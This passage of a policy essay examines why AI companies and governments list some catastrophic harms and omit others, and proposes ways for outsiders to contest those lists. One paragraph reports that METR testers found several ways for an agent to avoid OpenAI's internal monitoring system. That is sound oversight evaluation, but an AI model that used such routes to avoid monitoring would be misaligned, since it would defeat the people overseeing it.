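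Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 congressional elections. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), some of these groups want to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who propose them. POGO and Campaign Legal Center campaign on the influence of money and power in government, so they have their own reasons to emphasise such figures. However, anyone can check the lobbying totals against public records.

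The companies' lobbying spending shows that they can get a hearing, but not that they lobbied over which harms count as catastrophic. They lobby on other issues too, such as data centres, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The companies also want different things, and some favour more oversight, as Anthropic did when it endorsed SB 53.

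Much of the lobbying money was also spent too late to have shaped these decisions. POGO puts federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $37 million since the start of 2024, with roughly half of it in 2026. By then the companies had published their first lists, and the EU's Code and California's law had been written. Federal disclosures also don't cover lobbying in Sacramento or Brussels. The money could matter a great deal for the next federal law.

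The evidence from Brussels is more direct, though still circumstantial. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) cites experts involved in the drafting who said the Commission became less open around the time of the third draft, which moved discrimination off the main list. The timing is suspicious, but the drafters had a respectable legal argument for the change, regardless of who else favored it.

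### Security agencies' priorities

A second possibility is that the lists follow the concerns of security agencies. If so, they should put weapons and cyberattacks first, leave out governments' own uses of AI, and change when ministers redefine security. Official lists fit all three predictions. Britain dropped bias from its institute's remit when it renamed the institute, the American centre concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks, and both California and the EU exempt some government or military activity.

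Agencies also gain from these choices. A security body can more easily defend its budget if its work is plainly about security, and a government that leaves its own targeting systems off a list avoids awkward questions about them. Government lists are therefore not a neutral check on the companies' lists, though this doesn't mean that officials invented the threats.

Company lists fit the security explanation less well. Few things worry security officials more than nuclear weapons, yet only five of the twelve frameworks list them, and OpenAI moved them to a research category. Anthropic lists neither nuclear weapons nor cyberattacks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion even though governments worry about foreign influence operations.

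Loss of control is even harder to credit to American security officials. Nine of the twelve frameworks list it or automated AI research, but the American centre left it out of its stated priorities in 2025. Britain moved it to the top of its priorities only in late 2026.

### The outlook of AI safety researchers

That entry more likely came from the community of researchers who have worried about that harm longest. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues describe several overlapping groups that they think have merged into one. Its members draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, and on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They also study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

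Ahmed and colleagues looked at four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Money also helped spread these ideas. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of the community's projects through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his company went bankrupt. By then, members of the community were working in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

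If this outlook shaped the lists, they should include loss of control even where customers and governments were not asking for it, and rarely include present-day harms to particular groups. The frameworks roughly match this pattern. Anthropic's ranking by expected damage would also be familiar to people in effective altruism.

Some evidence suggests that researchers who study these two kinds of harm don't often work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to sort the papers into AI safety, which covers subjects such as loss of control, and AI ethics, which covers bias and other present harms. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. But by the same keyword method, about half of those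 authors (2,328 of 4,564) had work in both fields, so the division is less complete than the 83% figure alone would suggest.

*What holds AI safety together?* analyzed co-authorship in 200 safety papers and found that universities were more central to the network than the leading companies, which mostly kept to themselves. It describes the field as less a single community than a "trading zone" where separate institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power.

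The lists also omit some of this community's concerns. Anthropic leaves out persuasion, and no company framework lists reckless competition between developers, though researchers worried about extinction have warned about both. Companies seem to have adopted the concerns they could test models for and left out criticism of the companies themselves.

Ahmed and colleagues asked how the community sustains itself, and did not try to trace any company's list back to it. Even clear evidence that a list came from the community would not show that the community was wrong. Someone may fear loss of control because of the forums they read at university and still be right that models can break into a real company's systems, as OpenAI's did.

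Beliefs can also spread from companies to governments. Domino and Weedon suggest that published frameworks can shape society's view of which risks matter. They call this soft influence "cultural capture", linking to an article in *Regulation & Governance*. This is plausible, and it would explain, without any lobbying, why official and company lists resemble each other. But it is very hard to test. Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, a study of digital trade rules, concedes that social scientists have struggled to identify how capture arises. An official who agrees with a company may have absorbed its assumptions or read good evidence, and outsiders cannot tell which.

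### Dangers that suit an institution

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued more generally that no society can worry about everything, so people pick out the dangers that support their own institutions and values. Large hierarchies, for example, tend to fear threats to order, while small campaigning groups tend to fear hidden harm from large organisations.

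The idea fits AI well. Security agencies fear attackers, and companies fear criminal misuse of their models and malfunctions that their engineers can fix. Rights groups fear discrimination by powerful institutions, and their expertise counts for more when fundamental rights are on the list. They also need causes that their funders recognise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, names teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies among the groups that might press such a regulator for favourable rules because AI may threaten their livelihoods.

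Interests explain the lists too neatly, because a clever observer can say afterwards why any fear suits the institution that holds it. CDT Europe's call for a longer list of harms to rights fits its mission, but so does its worry that a broad entry on persuasion would threaten free speech. Knowing an institution's interests also doesn't establish whether a danger is real. Campaigners against asbestos, for example, may have enjoyed blaming large companies, but asbestos does cause cancer.

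### What testers can measure

OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be measurable, so ease of measurement has some effect on which harms make the lists. It helps explain why OpenAI put autonomous replication and nuclear weapons in its research categories, and why Cohere left out dangers when it considered the research on them immature.

Ease of measurement does not explain the lists in general. Discrimination is easy to test for by changing the name on a job application and seeing whether a model's answer changes, but only two companies list it. OpenAI had a working measure of persuasion when it dropped the category. Nine frameworks list loss of control or automated research, which are among the hardest dangers to measure.

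Concern about a harm can also lead a company to measure it. Google published its best evidence on manipulation after adding the category, and Anthropic ran its uplift trials because it wanted to know about biological weapons. Measurement probably explains which tests a company runs within a category better than it explains the categories.

The choice of measure can also serve an interest. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees complained that companies treat the diversity of people in generated images as the main test of ethics, although it captures only a small part of the problem. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details because they know far more about them than anyone in government. Who decided what to measure therefore matters when a company rejects a harm as unmeasurable.

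### An honest ranking

The most charitable explanation is that people at these companies listed the harms they thought would do the most damage. If so, assessors with different interests should often agree on which harms to list, the lists should change when the evidence does, and companies should be able to say how the harms they left out compare with the ones they included.

Biological weapons pass the first test very well, since companies, rival governments and the scientists' report all list them. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed also put weapons and cyberattack among the most severe risks. There is some evidence that cyber risk passes the second test, since OpenAI changed its plans when its models became more capable.

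This explanation does not easily account for the omitted harms. The same experts also gave high estimates for environmental harm, unemployment and concentration of power, none of which is a category in any company framework. A company could reasonably reject those estimates, but it would then need some of its own. OpenAI published no estimates when it dropped persuasion, nor did Anthropic when it explained how it chose its threats.

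Even a sincere ranking would depend on values, because somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that since a scientist can never be certain, whether to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would reliably prevent a harm. If the harm would cost $5 billion, the safeguard is worth buying if the harm's probability is above 1%. If the harm would cost $100 million, the probability has to be above 50%. Two people who agree about the evidence could therefore disagree about whether to act, because they disagree about how bad the harm is. Companies have asked for much less evidence before acting on biological weapons than CDT Europe wanted before giving any harm priority.

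The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. He said they can report a probability and let somebody else decide what to do. This is good advice, and a company that published its probabilities would let critics apply different values to the same evidence. But someone still has to make a value judgment about when an estimate is reliable enough to report. For a biological threat, that might mean deciding how many novices to recruit for a trial and when to stop testing.

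Freese (2026) writes in a short essay, *The Threshold Problem*, that whoever decides how much risk is acceptable "may have billions invested in continuing". That is a good reason to involve other people in the judgement, though it doesn't show that the judgement is wrong.

### Which explanations the record can separate

The table shows whether each of the five explanations fits each of seven choices. "Unclear" means that the explanation could fit the choice or its opposite, or that nobody has published the evidence that would settle it.

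| Choice | Profit | Security priorities | Research outlook | Measurement | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven of twelve companies list biological weapons | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Nine list loss of control or automated research | Unclear | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| None lists job losses | Fits | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI drops persuasion | Unclear | Does not fit | Does not fit | Unclear | Unclear |
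| OpenAI pauses work over cyber risk | Does not fit, at least in the short term | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic leaves out cyberattack | Unclear | Does not fit | Unclear | Does not fit | Unclear |
| Britain removes bias from its institute's remit | Unclear | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | Unclear |

No single explanation fits every row. Ease of measurement can't be the main one, because companies list some harms they can barely measure and omit others they could measure. Security priorities explain the government institutes' lists well but don't explain much about the companies' lists. The simplest commercial explanation, that companies list a harm only when doing so places no burden on them, is false.

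It is much harder to tell from the record whether a ranking reflects the research outlook or an honest judgement of the harms. Someone who believes that loss of control could end civilisation will sincerely rank it highly, and a published framework doesn't show whether that belief came from evidence or from friends.

When a list omits a harm, it is also hard to tell whether the omission reflects the company's interest in profit or its staff's sincere views. People who think job losses are the worst thing about AI are less likely to apply to an AI company, and a company is less likely to hire them to write its safety policy. The staff could then honestly list the harms they think matter most and produce a list that suits their employer, without anyone giving an improper instruction.

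Better records would help show why companies include or drop some harms. A low estimate of the harm from persuasion, written before OpenAI dropped the category, would support the view that the company ranked risks honestly. An internal memo about the cost of testing would suggest a financial motive. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that when companies don't log and justify revisions, outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable adaptation from a weaker promise. OpenAI logged the removal of persuasion but not the evidence behind it, so outsiders can only argue about its motives.

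## How outsiders could challenge the choice of harms

An outsider who thinks OpenAI was wrong to drop persuasion can publish an essay, talk to a journalist or write to the company. OpenAI doesn't have to reply to any of it. A process is contestable only if people outside the deciding body can challenge a choice, receive reasons and have the choice changed. That takes six things:

- published criteria, so that a challenger knows what to prove
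- a record of the harms that the deciding body considered and rejected
- standing, meaning a recognised right to propose a harm
- a duty to answer each serious proposal with reasons
- a decision or appeal in the hands of someone who did not draw up the list
- review at fixed dates, so that changing the list is routine and not an admission of error

Requiring companies to answer challenges probably matters most. A company that has to explain in writing why a harm fails its tests may discover that its reason is weak. If the reason is strong, critics can turn to something else.

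A company can name a harm it rejected and explain its decision without describing how to cause that harm. This limits the risk that a record of rejected harms would give criminals ideas, because the dangerous information is in the methods. The categories are already largely public, since MIT's repository contains 1,725 entries.

### How the existing processes score

In the table, "partly" means that a process meets the requirement only for some people, at some times or in outline.

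| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Record of rejected harms | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Standing to propose a harm | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Duty to answer with reasons | No | No | No | No | No |
| Independent decision or appeal | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
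| Scheduled review | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

OpenAI has the strongest provisions for review. It promises to assess its regulators' list at least every 12 months, considering new laws, model capabilities, incidents elsewhere in the industry and emerging standards. It does not list public proposals among these factors, and it says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. Anyone can report a safety incident through a form, and OpenAI promises to sort and investigate these reports, but the framework has no equivalent process for someone who thinks a category of harm is missing.

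Anthropic has to restate its selection criteria in every Risk Report, but its policy sets no date for reviewing the list of harms. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic updates its board on those reports every quarter, but this doesn't help when the policy lacks a rule. In the same policy, Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. So Anthropic accepts outside judgement in principle, at least about whether a model is safe enough.

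Google does not publish tests for choosing harms or a record of the harms it rejected. It is rated "partly" for review because it signed the EU Code, under which developers reassess their frameworks every year.

The EU process was fairly open while experts were drafting the Code, and anyone can still compare the drafts to see what the experts changed. Since then, the main formal route has been through the AI Office's scientific panel, which can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Members of the public can complain that a provider has broken the rules, and the Office is at least independent of that provider. But nobody who proposes a fifth named risk has a right to a reasoned reply. The AI Act requires the Office to encourage reviews of codes "as appropriate" but sets no date.

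California's statute defines what counts as catastrophic but doesn't explain how legislators chose the pathways. Anyone may petition a California agency to change a regulation, and the agency must normally respond in writing within 30 days, with reasons if it refuses. No process in the table includes a duty like this. But the definition of catastrophic risk is in a statute, which agencies can't amend, so a critic has to persuade a legislator or put a measure on the ballot. A ballot measure takes more than half a million signatures and therefore a lot of money.

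*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York has already copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and most of the people that definition may eventually affect can't vote in California.

### A list of dangerous chemicals

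The EU's chemicals law, REACH, has a candidate list of "substances of very high concern", and its procedure meets most of the six requirements. Under the law's criteria, a substance qualifies if, for example, it causes cancer, harms reproduction, or is toxic and also persists in the environment and builds up in living things. Another clause covers substances that raise an equivalent level of concern. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar clause for harms nobody had foreseen, but SB 53 has no such clause.

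A member state, or the European Chemicals Agency at the Commission's request, starts the process by submitting a dossier of evidence. Anyone then has 45 days to comment. If the comments raise a dispute, a committee of member states considers it. If the committee can't agree unanimously, the Commission decides. Companies can challenge the result in the EU courts.

The list grew from 15 substances in October 2008 to about 250 by 2025. One of them is bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. The agency listed it as toxic for reproduction in January 2017, after a proposal from France. The plastics industry's association sued repeatedly, and the EU's highest court was still dismissing its appeals in March 2023. Bisphenol A stayed on the list throughout, so the industry could challenge the listing in court without delaying it.

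The procedure has two weaknesses that matter for AI. Only public authorities can submit a dossier, so in 2008 the Swedish non-profit ChemSec published a rival list of 267 substances that it believed met the legal criteria. It could only press governments to act on them. The agency also mostly considers substances one at a time. Some manufacturers replaced bisphenol A with its close relative bisphenol S, which the agency added to the official list only in January 2023. An AI framework could leave a similar gap by listing manipulation in conversation but not manipulation through thousands of automated posts.

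When a substance joins the candidate list, suppliers mainly have to tell customers that a product contains it. Stricter controls may follow, but listing alone doesn't ban the substance. Because the initial consequences are mild, it is easier to list something on incomplete evidence. A developer could similarly list a harm for study without giving it the staff and safeguards that biological weapons receive, which is a possible answer to Anthropic's argument for focusing on a few threats.

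### Petitions and public comment in America

American federal law gives any "interested person" the right to ask an agency to make, change or repeal a rule. An agency that refuses has to say why, at least briefly, and the petitioner can often challenge the refusal in court.

In the most famous petition of this kind, filed in October 1999, nineteen organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency to recognise greenhouse gases from new cars as harmful and regulate them. The agency invited comments, received more than 50,000, and refused in September 2003. It said that it lacked the authority and that regulation would be unwise anyway, partly because the president had other programmes to address climate change.

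In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected this answer by five votes to four. It held that the agency had to base its reasons on whether the gases endangered public health or welfare, not on its views about policy. In December 2009 the agency found that the gases did.

OpenAI's explanation for dropping persuasion has much the same weakness as the agency's refusal. OpenAI defended a choice of safeguards but didn't show which of the five tests persuasion fails. Under a rule like the Supreme Court's, it would have had to show this.

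But the petitioners waited ten years for the finding, and in 2025 the agency moved to rescind it. Developers replace AI models every few months, so any version of this procedure for AI would need deadlines.

Public comment is also easy to abuse. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them in favor of repeal, and one college student had generated another 7.7 million against it. AI has since made this kind of fraud much cheaper.

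Genuine comments can skew a decision too. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied 40 federal rules and found that agencies tended to change them in the direction business commenters wanted. Given how much AI companies already spend on influence, a consultation about harms could easily favor them as well. To reduce this risk, officials should respond to arguments and ignore how many people repeat them, and anyone who submits evidence should have to disclose who paid for it.

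### Duties for social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act itself lists the categories of risk that very large platforms must assess, including effects on elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. The platforms must repeat the assessment every year, pay for an independent audit and publish reports on both.

The Act had a clear success with TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok launched the rewards in France and Spain without first submitting a risk assessment, and the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 over the danger of addiction, especially among children. In August, less than four months later, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU. The regulator had acted on a harm that would probably not appear on a list defined by deaths from a single incident, because addictive design injures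 people one at a time.

The published assessments have been less useful. The first ones appeared in November 2024 and were hard to compare because the platforms had used their own methods. A month later, the Commission began investigating how TikTok had managed election risks in Romania, where the constitutional court had just annulled the first round of a presidential vote. Election manipulation was already on the legal list. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for deceptive design and poor transparency, not for a bad risk assessment.

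The Act also lets approved researchers request data from platforms. Outsiders would need similar access to AI companies' data, because a right to propose a harm is of little use if the company holds all the evidence. A group that suspects a chatbot is influencing voters can test it in a laboratory, but only the developer can see what millions of people ask it during an election.

### Hazard levels set by agencies

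American politicians have begun to propose taking the choice of harms away from companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would have public agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level. The agencies would include NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. They would have six months to publish the levels, after testing them against real incidents.

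The proposal is modeled on the systems for classifying nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities by hazard, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for work with germs. Both are sensible precedents for deciding how much protection a known danger needs, but they are less helpful for deciding which dangers to include, because a laboratory usually knows which germs it has, whereas a general-purpose AI model can contribute to very different kinds of harm.

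The proposal has already chosen the harms its levels would cover, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Agencies would decide how dangerous a model is in each area, but the proposal describes no way for anyone to suggest a fourth. If the agencies used ordinary rulemaking, the public would have the right to comment and petition. However, federal law exempts military functions from those requirements, and a list written partly by defence and intelligence agencies might be exempt.

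The proposal is unusually good on military AI, which most other lists leave out. Systems for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before deployment, and contractors would have to tell the government about known risks and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability. These rules would create evidence that legislators could ask for after a strike like the one in Minab, but they would not give the public any say over how the armed forces use AI.

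Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has set out a plan with a wider scope. Its six principles are meant to address "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). That wording could cover discrimination or job losses, but it also leaves more room for argument about what a regulator should do first.

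### Asking insurers for a price

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes using insurers to estimate the cost of severe AI risks. The American government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, through a Treasury programme set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Carpenter wants the government to run the same exercise for AI.

An official could describe a scenario, such as a cyberattack that closes a region's hospitals for a week, and have each insurer work out what it would owe. The exercise doesn't require a past disaster, and it would produce a published estimate from people who don't build the models, which company lists badly lack. Insurers have a reason to take the question seriously, because a firm that greatly underestimates its losses can go bankrupt.

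But such an exercise measures only insured losses. Suppose insurers estimate that the hospital attack would cost them $8 billion, and that a manipulated national election would cost them almost nothing because nobody is insured against it. Anyone who ranked harms by these figures would conclude that the election barely mattered. The estimates also assume that the event happens, so they don't measure its probability, which is what most of the disagreement about AI concerns.

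Somebody also has to choose the scenarios. That could be an advantage, because it is easy to let outsiders propose them. Each added scenario takes up some of the insurers' analysts' time but doesn't delay any product. Treasury officials could accept a few public proposals each year and also ask insurers to estimate uninsured losses, although insurers have no special expertise in those.

### Evaluators inside the companies

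Outside evaluators now work within Anthropic and OpenAI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

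Evaluators with this kind of access can change what a company does. In October, METR reported on a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

That test concerned a danger OpenAI already recognised. It is less clear whether evaluators may also question the list of harms. METR's staff at Anthropic could presumably write that cyberattack belongs among the priority threats, since the company can't veto their conclusions, but Anthropic hasn't promised to respond. At OpenAI, the answer depends on the scope each organisation negotiated. The federal examiners in the November proposal would have full access to models and facilities, but their job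 would be to check safeguards, and their remit would be limited to national security.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses on third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading companies. An auditor of practices normally begins with the harms that a company or a standard has named. Developers could change this with very little effort by asking every evaluator which harm they would add and which they would remove, and publishing the answers alongside their own.

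Evaluators may still hesitate to embarrass a company that can end their access. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil argues that letting developers pick their auditors creates a conflict of interest, and he would require liability insurance instead. Anthropic chooses the external reviewers of its Risk Reports, but its rules address part of the problem. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income.

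### What a citizens' panel can decide

Evaluators' expertise in AI models gives them no special authority to judge whether a stolen election is worse than a billion-dollar theft. A citizens' panel, made up of ordinary people chosen to resemble the population, hears evidence and decides such questions.

Two British juries on AI in 2019 give some idea of how well this works. The organisers recruited 18 people in Coventry and 18 in Manchester, and each group met for five days. The jurors heard from expert witnesses and considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors with patients, screening job applicants, and deciding which offenders should go to a rehabilitation programme instead of court. For each use, they weighed a more accurate system against one that could explain its decisions.

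Van der Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in artificial intelligence decision-making*, report that the jurors preferred accuracy to explanation in the two medical cases, but valued explanation at least as highly in the cases about jobs and criminal justice. This distinction is sensible because a patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, while a rejected applicant may need to know why they were rejected to challenge the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, helped commission the juries and used their findings when preparing its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

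The juries did not choose a list of catastrophic harms, and a panel would do some parts of that task badly. Five days of evidence won't enable a bus driver to estimate how much a model helps someone grow a virus, so specialists should make that estimate. A panel should decide whether the loss of a fair election is a severe harm when nobody dies, because a bus driver is as qualified as any chief executive to judge that.

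A panel is also harder for organised groups to pack than a public consultation, because its members don't volunteer on behalf of a cause. But the organisers still choose the witnesses and write the questions, so a company that ran its own panel could influence the result.

### A petition to list manipulation

Suppose OpenAI adopted a procedure that met all six requirements, and a group of election researchers used it to ask the company to make large-scale manipulation a tracked category again. The invented timetable below covers 22 weeks.

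| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The researchers file a petition with a threat model, evidence, a proposed threshold and a list of their funders |
| 25 January | OpenAI confirms that the petition is complete and publishes it |
| 25 January to 11 March | Anyone may submit evidence for 45 days |
| 12 April | OpenAI publishes its answer, test by test |
| 24 April to 9 May | A citizens' panel meets over two weekends to consider severity |
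| 14 June | Five independent reviewers publish a decision with reasons |

The petition describes a group that uses a model to hold private conversations with 2 million voters before an election decided by 100,000 votes. Each person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two votes, so the group needs slightly more than 50,000 people to switch, or about 2.5% of those it reaches. The researchers therefore propose that OpenAI add safeguards once controlled trials show that a model can change the votes of 2.5% of the people it talks to.

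Outsiders have some good evidence on AI persuasion, including Google's nine studies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. OpenAI once rated GPT-4o borderline Medium for persuasion, so it can't easily say the ability is impossible to assess.

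Commenters would point out gaps in the evidence. A 3.9-point shift on a preference scale doesn't mean that 3.9% of people change their vote, since most may just like their own candidate a little less. The volunteers in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, while real voters might close the chat window. A rival campaign could use the same model. Google found no significant effect on donations, which is another reason to doubt that a change of opinion always leads to action.

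Some evidence may be too dangerous to publish, such as a training method that makes a model much more persuasive. The researchers could put it in a confidential annex for OpenAI and the reviewers, and publish a summary of what it shows. A petition about biological weapons would need far more secrecy than one about persuasion, and the public might see only the conclusion and the reviewers' names. That is a loss, but outsiders would still get more than they do now.

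In its answer, OpenAI has to apply each of its five tests to manipulation. It may argue that monitoring accounts works better than testing models, but the reviewers would treat this as an argument about safeguards. The citizens' panel considers whether the loss of a fair national election should count as severe harm in itself. If the panel decides that it should, the researchers no longer have to show that the new government would start a war.

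The reviewers then have four options.

| Decision | Evidence that would justify it | What OpenAI does next |
|---|---|---|
| Track it | Trials show changes in real votes near the threshold, and voters willingly talk to such systems | Sets a capability threshold and safeguards, including security against theft |
| Research it | The effect is real, but its size or reach outside the laboratory is uncertain | Develops better tests and reports within a year, when the reviewers decide again |
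| Refer it | The danger is real, but a developer can do little about it | Gives the evidence to election authorities and the EU's AI Office |
| Reject it | The effect soon fades, or ordinary campaign material works just as well | Publishes the reasons and the evidence that would reopen the question |

On present evidence, the petition would probably place manipulation in the research category. The laboratory results are too consistent to dismiss, but nobody has shown that a model can change enough votes in a real election. That outcome would be a modest victory for the researchers, but it would give manipulation a place in the framework and a date for the next decision, neither of which it has had since April 2025.

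Twenty-two weeks is a long time in AI, but the petition would not delay any release while the reviewers considered it, and OpenAI could still add a harm overnight in an emergency. The company would need to complete the full procedure only when removing a harm, because wrongly removing one can leave people unprotected, which is worse than the effort wasted by wrongly adding one.

Answering petitions could also distract the people who guard against biological weapons. OpenAI could limit this by accepting perhaps four petitions a year, combining similar ones and refusing repeats that contain no new evidence. It could also tell the reviewers which existing work would lose staff if they added a category, so that they had to weigh that loss. Groups would compete for the four places, and well-funded ones might win, so the independent reviewers should choose which petitions to hear.

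A company can still ignore a procedure it invented. OpenAI could reduce that risk by putting the procedure in its Frontier Governance Framework instead of the voluntary Preparedness Framework. It might then be fined under SB 53 for refusing to follow the procedure, though nobody has tested whether the law covers this. OpenAI could also delete the procedure, but it has promised to publicly justify material changes to the governance framework.
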